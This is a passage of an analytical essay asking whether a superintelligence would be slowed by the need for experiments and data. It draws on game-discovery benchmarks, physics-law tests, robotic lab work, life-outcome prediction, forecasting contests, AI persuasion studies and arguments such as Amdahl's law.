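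By 20 November, ARC Prize also listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the harness used for these scores, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to GPT-6's Provider Adapter result. The listed scores probably shouldn't be compared with 62.7%.

### Thinking harder to take fewer actions

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game.

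More reasoning also reduced the number of actions. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the highest. The highest setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because games took fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model. By thinking harder, a player of these games can choose more revealing moves and learn more from each one, whereas harder thinking couldn't reduce the number of tosses needed to identify a double-headed coin. However, beating people doesn't show how close Astra came to the fewest possible actions.

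A familiar style of game can reduce that number too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that this could have let the company train for similar puzzles, even without training on the exact games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game built from common ideas before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

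A system that correctly states a rule before making any move is relying on a prior. A prior helps when a new problem resembles old ones, and a superintelligence would presumably have excellent priors. The weaker result on the unfamiliar game suggests that a prior can help much less when a problem is less familiar. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage from priors by keeping the scored games private and making them quite different from the public ones.

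The older ARC tests give a system a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and it has to infer the rule without choosing which examples to see. In October 2026 Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the first of these tests and 57.5% on the second, but only 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three tests. Being able to infer a rule from examples someone else has picked is evidently not enough to find a goal, explore and act efficiently, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. The tests use different scoring, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

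Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that systems built on language models can learn unfamiliar rules by experiment. But unlike diseases or new materials, the benchmark's games were designed so that a beginner could work them out in about 20 minutes. The games also don't change while the player thinks.

### The same game with and without instructions

*DiG-bench* (2026), another test of discovery in games, compares how Google's Gemini played one game with and without the rules. With the rules, it beat 7 of 8 levels in 1,558 steps, or about 220 steps per level beaten. Without them, it beat 2 of 8 in 1,039 steps, or about 520 per level beaten. There was only one run of each kind, so the exact ratio means little, but Gemini could clearly play much of the game when given the rules it had failed to find on its own.

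The same project rebuilt the logic of five ARC games using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. People had needed fewer steps than AI systems on the original games, but they lost this advantage on the text versions. This suggests that some of the early gap between people and AI came from visual and spatial reasoning. The evidence is mixed, because Opus 4.6 had played one of the original grid games almost perfectly when its harness supplied a good strategy. The text versions also couldn't reproduce puzzles that depend on space.

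### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Learning to predict a system is different from finding the law behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for this difference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets moving under Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

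The researchers then trained the network further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it had already learned something like Newton's law, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. Its answers were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described those answers, they got a complicated expression that looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The network seemed to be using rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

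One objection is that the network could do its task without learning about forces. A planet's past positions reveal the shape of its orbit, and anyone who knows the shape can predict the next position. Kepler described planetary orbits by their shape decades before Newton explained them. The network found a way to predict the data, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding Newton's law instead.

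Another objection is that the result depends on how the researchers set up the training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) changed three things: the network predicted positions as continuous numbers, trained on slightly noisy data, and eventually received only the most recent positions. The first two changes led it to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. With the third, it could no longer rely on the shape of a long stretch of orbit, and it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

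This weakens any claim that transformers can't find physical laws. But the third change also supplied an assumption from physics, that the immediate past is enough to predict the future. The researchers knew this assumption would help. A superintelligence studying a new system would have to choose its own, though it could try many and test each on fresh data. The original experiment is a good reason not to treat accurate forecasts as proof of understanding, but it is weak evidence about a system that can reason about forces, propose a formula and design a test.

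### Choosing experiments to find a law

Other benchmarks let the AI choose the experiments. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) has ten simulated worlds based on scientific models from fields such as psychology and ecology. The AI picks what to measure, and the benchmark scores its choices by expected information gain. The AI must then explain its findings well enough for another AI to make predictions from them. GPT-4o struggled with both tasks, and letting it build explicit statistical models didn't reliably help.

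*NewtonBench* (2025) tries to prevent an AI from simply remembering textbook physics. It alters known laws, for example by changing how a force depends on distance, and asks the AI to find the altered law by experimenting on a simulation. It has 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. The best models of the time could find many of the simpler laws, but they did worse as the simulated systems became more complicated and were very sensitive to measurement noise.

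In *NewtonBench*, access to a tool for running code helped weaker models, which made mistakes in calculation, but could make stronger models worse. The stronger models tended to stop exploring too soon and settle for a formula that fitted the data they already had. More computing power can therefore be harmful if a system uses it to refine a poor hypothesis instead of running another experiment.

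Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 later rose more than a hundredfold in six months, so these failures may be poor evidence about current systems, let alone a superintelligence. Noise is a more lasting problem, because it limits even a system with unlimited reasoning ability. Simulations also leave out much of what makes real experiments slow, such as contaminated samples and instruments that nobody has built yet.

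### More thinking or more information

When a system fails, it can be hard to tell whether it reasoned badly or lacked a fact. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these causes in small language models. They had a model continue each unfinished attempt at a mathematics or science problem several times from the same point. They called the difficulty an execution bottleneck if at least one continuation reached the right answer, and a knowledge bottleneck if none did.

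They then tried three ways of helping models whose attempts had gone wrong: a prompt to think again, such as "Wait, is that correct?"; relevant information from a stronger model, without the answer; and, as a control, information meant for a different problem. Where the models seemed to lack knowledge, the prompt helped a little, the irrelevant information hardly at all, and the relevant information much more.

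These apparent knowledge gaps were far more common in science than in mathematics, as we would expect if science depends more on particular facts. Larger models also made better use of the information they received. A system that knows more may therefore need less help and gain more from each new fact.

The team used these findings to train a model with 4 billion parameters to ask a stronger model questions when the smaller model got stuck. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved 46% of a set of hard problems, up from 21% before this training. A model more than three times its size solved about 42%.

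The division between the two kinds of failure is approximate. If a model has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer from some point, eight continuations will all fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so most such cases would look like missing knowledge even though more attempts would eventually succeed. A hint from a stronger model may supply a step of reasoning as well as a fact.

More importantly, the stronger model already had the missing information, so a superintelligence that had read everything that model had read wouldn't need to ask. The experiment shows that models often fail because they lack information, and that more reflection is a poor substitute. It doesn't show how often the necessary information is missing from the world's existing records.

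### Work in real laboratories

Laboratory studies come closer to that question. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. The experiments used cell-free synthesis, which mixes the protein-making parts of cells in a liquid instead of growing living cells. The model proposed mixtures, robots tested them, and the results guided the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to produce than the previous best.

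This shows that an AI can improve a real process by choosing experiments and learning from them. A better reasoner might have found the same mixture with far fewer than 36,000 tests. The number of rounds may affect speed more than the number of tests, because robots can test thousands of mixtures in parallel but each round has to wait for the previous round's results. The main result is for a single protein, and people still had to prepare materials and look after the equipment.

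Anthropic says that benefits such as faster laboratory research depend on AI being able to act in the physical world, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, including unscrewing a bottle cap. The model also did better than most specialised systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

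A dispute over an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's reasoning from data that people collected. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, Claude may still have noticed something important that the researchers had missed. But it would have done so by reasoning from four years of laboratory work, so the discovery would not show that reasoning can replace such work. Measuring Claude's contribution would require comparing its output with the information the group gave it. A fairer test of how much laboratory work an AI can replace would be to give it only the results published before the group began and ask it to predict what the group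 later found.

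## Predicting people and societies

Nobody knows whether a teenager's school grades or the result of an election follow rules that a forecaster could find. Forecasts of such things are often poor, and researchers disagree about why. The records may lack facts that matter, or they may contain enough facts but nobody has found the right model. The outcome may also depend on chance events that happen after the forecast. A superintelligence might find a missing model by thinking, but it would have to collect missing facts. If the outcome depends on later chance events, it could only wait and update its forecast.

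### Telling the explanations apart

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a forecast's error into two parts. Let X be everything the forecaster knows about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) the forecast. The average squared error is then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term measures how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because no method of analysis can reduce it. The second term, learning error, measures how far the forecast is from the true average outcome for such people.

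Suppose that among children who gave the same survey answers, half end up with a grade average of 2 and half with 4. The best single forecast is 3, which has a squared error of 1. A model that forecasts 3.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error. Better reasoning about the same survey could remove the 0.25 but not the 1.

"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word here, because one more survey question might separate the two halves perfectly and reduce the error to zero. The term covers both facts nobody recorded and chance events that came later, and telling them apart takes other evidence.

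| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Nobody measured the relevant facts | A new kind of data from before the forecast date makes forecasts much better |
| A better model exists | A new method, or more examples to learn from, improves forecasts that use the same facts about each person |
| Later chance events decide the outcome | More data from before the forecast date hardly help, but forecasts improve as the outcome gets closer |

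The last of these is the hardest to establish, since there could always be some fact that nobody thought to record. It also depends on who is forecasting. A cardiologist with a scan might have predicted a parent's fatal heart attack that a sociologist with a questionnaire would put down to bad luck.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2020. It used data from a study that followed thousands of families with children born around 2000 in 20 large US cities. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables about each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for some of the children, including school grades (shown for 2,121 children), eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. They had to predict these outcomes for the rest.

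The scoring used R², which is 0 for a forecaster who gives every child the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best score for grades was 0.19. R² is based on squared errors, so the winner's typical error was only about 10% smaller than if they had given every child the average grade (√0.81 = 0.9). Material hardship was about as predictable as grades, and the best scores for the other four outcomes were near 0.05.

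Salganik's team also ran a simple statistical model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this model.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that these scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Eviction affected 6% of the families in the training data, while 23% had someone in job training.

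The failure of so many different methods is decent evidence that the data contained no model that was easy to find. It is much weaker evidence against models that are hard to find, because every team used data on the same couple of thousand children and would have missed a pattern that takes 200,000 examples to find.

### What the algorithm missed

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and held 114 interviews. They chose many children whose grades were far better or far worse than the best algorithm had predicted.

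The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy the researchers call Charles, but he got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put an end to this, and his grades recovered. Another student, Bella, lost her father after the last survey the algorithm could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out.

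Other errors came from facts that existed at the time but that the survey missed. Lola's average was higher than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), apparently because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Hennessey's average was lower than predicted (1.25 against 2.71). When the survey asked how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest answer, "not very close", which didn't show that the two physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

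What mattered differed from one family to the next, so the interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have corrected the predictions. Each new question may reduce irreducible error, but it also makes the average outcome for each combination of answers harder to learn unless the study recruits more families. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

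These stories can't show how much of the total error each cause explains. A family that knows the outcome can usually find a reason for it, and other children may have lost a father without their grades falling.

### Other data, other outcomes

Later studies give very different results depending on the outcome and the data. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict individual lifespans from basic social and demographic facts. Its best combination of algorithms reached an R² of 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years, so it could barely distinguish people who died young from those who lived to old age. Medical records might have helped a good deal, but the study doesn't show how much.

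*Large language models predict cognition and education* is more encouraging. It applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and found that the essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The useful information had been in the essays for decades, but no reader had been good enough to extract it. A superintelligence might find many more archives like this. However, cognitive ability and education are fairly stable traits, and there is no reason to expect essays to predict an eviction.

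### When people react to the forecast

An eclipse happens on schedule whether or not astronomers announce it. People read forecasts and change their plans, which social scientists call reflexivity.

Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast each evening of how many cars will cross a bridge the next morning. Some drivers avoid the bridge if the number is high, so that after a forecast of x, the number who come is

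g(x) = 900 − x/2.

If the service forecasts 900 cars, only 450 come, but if it forecasts 600, all 600 come. A forecast x is self-consistent if x = g(x), where g(x) is the number of cars that come when the forecast is x. Such a forecast is still right after everyone has reacted to it.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that a published election forecast can be correct even if voters react to it. If their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must match the outcome it produces. At a forecast of zero, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at the highest possible forecast, it can't be higher. Somewhere in that range, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast.

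Finding that point requires knowing how people react, which somebody has to observe. The traffic service could find it by publishing each morning's count as its next forecast. If it first forecast 900 cars, it would count 450, then 675, then about 562, and the counts would gradually settle on 600. If drivers reacted four times as strongly, so that g(x) = 1,800 − 2x, a forecast of 600 would still be right. But a service that used the same method and first forecast 650 would count 500 cars, then 800, then 200, and the counts would never settle.

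Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, because people react to it. Suppose a bar has 100 regulars who all come if the forecast attendance is below 60 and all stay at home otherwise. Any forecast below 60 brings in 100 people, and any other brings in nobody, so every published number is wrong. An unlimited reasoner would know how many people were coming and could write the number in a sealed envelope, but it couldn't tell the regulars without making the number wrong. This happens because attendance changes suddenly at 60. If each regular had a different limit, spread evenly from 1 to 100, a forecast of 50 would bring in 50 people.

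A question about people can also have more than one right answer. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe a forecast that it will survive, it survives. The forecaster can't choose between the two on accuracy, and publishing either one decides what happens to the bank. A superintelligence that many people trusted would have this sort of power even if it only wanted to make correct forecasts.

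### Two predictions about AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they argue, most of the error comes from chance in the events themselves, and people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

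They offered two examples that evidence could test. AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. Nor would it do so at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that it wasn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience, or poor calibration in forecasters. (A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.)

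### AI in forecasting contests

The usual human standard for forecasting is the superforecaster, someone whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Some ForecastBench questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, while others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named system had done before.

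The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, emphasized this in *Not So Fast*. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone with little updating, although teams do better, and that some of the platform questions were about things like football goals. The company also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices, and reports that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

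Some evidence supports the suspicion. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, compared the forecasters on ForecastBench against the market price each had received with the question. By 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So on these questions, an AI or a person could have matched or beaten nearly every forecaster by copying the market price.

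Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest against humans, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such wins closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

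Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters faces a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the bots, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
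| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either side was better. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard.

Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with trained people, and no strict test shows it clearly ahead. The contests also mix geopolitics with prices, sport and company news, so their results are little guide to forecasting elections or wars in particular. But if people are already close to the limit, AI should now level off at about their standard. The bots' score barely moved between spring and summer, which fits that view, but one season is too short to show whether progress has stopped or only paused.

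### Better than people, or close to the limit

Even a clear win for AI wouldn't show how much room was left. Imagine a set of events that each have an 80% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. The usual score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who always says q can expect

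0.8 × 0.2 + (0.8 − q)².

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and forecasts are graded by Brier score, where lower is better. On average, a person who says 65% scores 0.1825, an AI that says 70% scores 0.17, and the best possible forecast scores 0.16. A contest can show the person's and the AI's scores but not the best possible score, because each event happens only once and the results don't reveal its true chance.

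New information can also lower the limit. Suppose a measurement would show that half of these events are certain and the other half have a 60% chance. The best possible score would then fall to 0.12, the average of 0 and 0.24. A forecaster who had reached the old limit by reasoning could reach the new one only by taking the measurement.

One way around the problem is to study a world that researchers can rerun. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game and play it on many times to see how often each outcome follows from that position. They can then compare a forecast with these frequencies instead of with a single result. They can also change one thing in the saved game and see what difference it makes. It is uncertain how far the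 lessons apply to real countries, which are harder to forecast.

Most decisions depend on cause and effect. A government wants to know what a policy would do, which is a question about doing in Pearl's sense. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they were much worse at forecasts of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than at ordinary ones. Their skill at forecasting decades ahead is almost untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes to give a probability of 7%, which may not be possible to check until 2040.

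Some evidence suggests that skill can extend the range of forecasts. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters were evidently well short of the limit on how far ahead such events can be predicted. Superforecasters may be short of it too, but there is no agreed estimate of this limit for societies like the two-week estimate for the weather.

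### Persuasion

A persuader's task is in one respect easier than a forecaster's, because a persuader can watch how the other person responds and adjust, as the pinball player with a camera does, so it doesn't need to foresee the whole conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people over nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy question. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat.

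| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

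The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of claims, and more closely than with the number of accurate claims. None of this suggests that the AI understood the person it was talking to more deeply.

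Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but in this one it apparently decided the result. They could reply that speed is the sort of minor limitation they had set aside, and that simple tools would make up for it. The platform blocked copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers as a campaign office would.

The experiments barely test the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interest. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. These donors did give up money, but people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus for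 the same reason.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

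A proper test of the prediction would involve persuading people to give up something they badly wanted to keep, and an ethics committee would be right to reject it. Records of AI-run fraud might show that such persuasion happens, but not whether a skilled human fraudster would have done as well with the same victims.

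## Would the need for experiments slow a superintelligence?

Many people think that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Their case has four premises:

1. Important goals, such as curing cancer, depend on facts that existing data do not contain.
2. Finding those facts takes slow physical steps, such as growing cells or following patients for years.
3. Better reasoning cannot do much to reduce the number of steps or the time each one takes.
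4. Simulations and parallel work cannot replace the steps.

If all four hold for a goal, progress towards it will be slow however intelligent the machine is. They may hold for some goals but not others.

Kevin Kelly gave an early version of the argument in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a prediction that a smarter-than-human AI would work out how artificial proteins fold within hours, order some by email and have a working nanomachine within days. Kelly says "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. In his view, nobody could learn how the body works just by reading every scientific paper ever published, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He hopes AI will speed up science significantly,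 but thinks the slow metabolism of living things will often limit how fast it can go.

Part of the scenario he mocked now looks less far-fetched. AI systems can predict most protein structures and design new proteins in days, though they learned from half a century of laboratory measurements.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) gives a more formal reason to think that data are the bottleneck. Benthall was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own intelligence faster and faster. He treats skill at prediction as essential to intelligence and lists four ways a Bayesian reasoner could improve it: calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start with a better prior or get better data. Accuracy has a ceiling, since no calculation can be better than perfect, and speed depends on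 the hardware. The reasoner can't use evidence to choose a better prior, because a prior is what it believes before seeing any evidence. Only data have no upper limit, and the reasoner has to interact with the world to get them.

These limits exist, but they may be very high. No real system comes close to perfect Bayesian updating, and existing data can contain answers that nobody has had the computing power to extract, as with the noisy switch panel. Benthall acknowledges that his argument isn't decisive and that the difficulty of collecting data depends on the machine's surroundings.

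In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a similar case about ordinary work. He argues that AI systems are good at programming partly because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice, and training a model on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing examples to build today's coding models. He doesn't think more efficient learning would solve the problem, because even a very efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist.

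Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), thinks people could create much of this data quickly. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would record about 300 years of experience, far more than any apprentice gets. Davidson expects future AI to learn at least as efficiently as people do, so recordings like these could teach it most of the job. Skills specific to one role would take longer, since the AI would have to shadow the person who has them.

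Davidson is less sure that companies would cooperate. Many depend on knowledge that their rivals lack, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. He thinks an AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, or train an AI that works only for that firm. But managers might hold out for more money or distrust the AI company, and employees might refuse to help train their replacements. He still guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion, because once one firm had adopted it, the others would struggle to compete.

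In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about this kind of learning. They argue that much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, and that an AI can't always pick it up by watching. It may have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

Recordings are also limited to teaching an AI what people already know how to do. Three hundred years of footage from cancer laboratories would show how researchers plan experiments and handle samples, but it wouldn't show whether an untested drug works. Davidson's proposal is therefore a good answer to Reed's worry about ordinary jobs, but a much weaker one to Kelly's point about cancer.

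### How much time faster thinking saves

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares illustrate the problem with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast as before.

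Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the total time goes on steps that become s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a drug programme that lasts ten years, seven of which are clinical trials. The other three go on research and design, which an AI might speed up by thinking faster.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
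|---|---|---|
| Research and design ten times as fast | 7.3 years | 1.4-fold |
| Research and design instant | 7 years | 1.4-fold |
| Trials cut to 2 years, nothing else changed | 5 years | 2-fold |
| Trials cut to 2 years, research and design instant | 2 years | 5-fold |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, making it instant saves less than four more months. Shortening the trials saves years, so the dispute is largely about whether a superintelligence could shorten them.

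The formula covers a single programme with a fixed list of steps. Better reasoning can also save a great deal of time by reducing the number of failed attempts, even if it never shortens a trial. Suppose nine out of ten drugs fail, and each attempt takes the full ten years. A company that tried one drug at a time would wait 100 years on average for a success, but only ten if it could pick the right drug first. Real companies test many drugs at once and abandon most failures early, so much of the gain would be in money.

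### Software, chemistry and human ageing

How much the delays matter also depends on the field. Suppose a discovery takes 20 rounds of experiments, each of which has to wait for the results of the round before, and a better reasoner could do it in five. With some rough assumptions about how long a round takes, the totals are:

| Field | One round | 20 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
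| Chemistry | 2 weeks | 40 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Human ageing | 10 years | 200 years | 50 years |

The better reasoner is four times as fast in every field, but its study of ageing still takes half a century. The length of experiments also varies more within each field than the table shows. Some chemical reactions finish in seconds, and training a large AI model can take months.

To study ageing without running 20 ten-year trials in a row, researchers use mice, which live for only two or three years, and look for signs in the blood that would show within months whether a treatment is working. A superintelligence might find such a sign quickly, and could check it against blood samples taken decades ago if the donors' later medical records survived. But this would show only that the sign predicts how long people live. Whether a drug that changes the sign makes people live longer is a question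 about doing, in Pearl's sense, and the old samples might not be enough to answer it. At least one long trial would probably still be necessary.

### Trading thought for experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they think the shopping-trip analogy overstates the problem. Scientists can often replace experiments with extra thought, while a shopper can't usually replace the hour in the shop with extra driving.

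They suggest several ways to do this. A superintelligence might realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is just as reliable. It might run many quick, unreliable tests and combine the results. It might also test many things at once and then work out the result for each, as the technician did with the mixed water samples. It could invent better equipment. For example, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. Sometimes it could skip the test and build something that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right.

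People already do some of these things. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA, was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Anyone judging by the project's early pace would have badly underestimated how fast it would go. But 11 years of work came first, and it isn't clear how much of that better thinking could have replaced.

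Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Software engineers experiment constantly because experiments are easy for them to run. Engineers who build space probes can't risk many failures, so they plan very carefully and include general-purpose equipment for new experiments later. People evidently run more experiments than they need to. A mind that could do a year's thinking in an hour would find experiments slow by comparison, and would probably run fewer of them.

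Building for every possibility is harder in medicine than in satellite design, because a pill containing ten possible remedies would have ten sets of side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the designers of GPS satellites included both a clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They conclude that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker constraint than it seems, but they don't estimate how much weaker.

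### A simulated search with slow tests

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to measure how much intelligence helps when tests take a fixed time. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

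β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one. If 5% of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 0.145 and 0.905, so the superintelligent agent finds one about six times as fast. Its advantage grows if useful hypotheses are rarer, but never beyond ninefold (0.9/0.1).

He then ran a fuller simulation, in which some discoveries had to come before others. The average times to finish were:

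| Type of test | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Agent that always picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 1 unit of time each | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical, 100 units each | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

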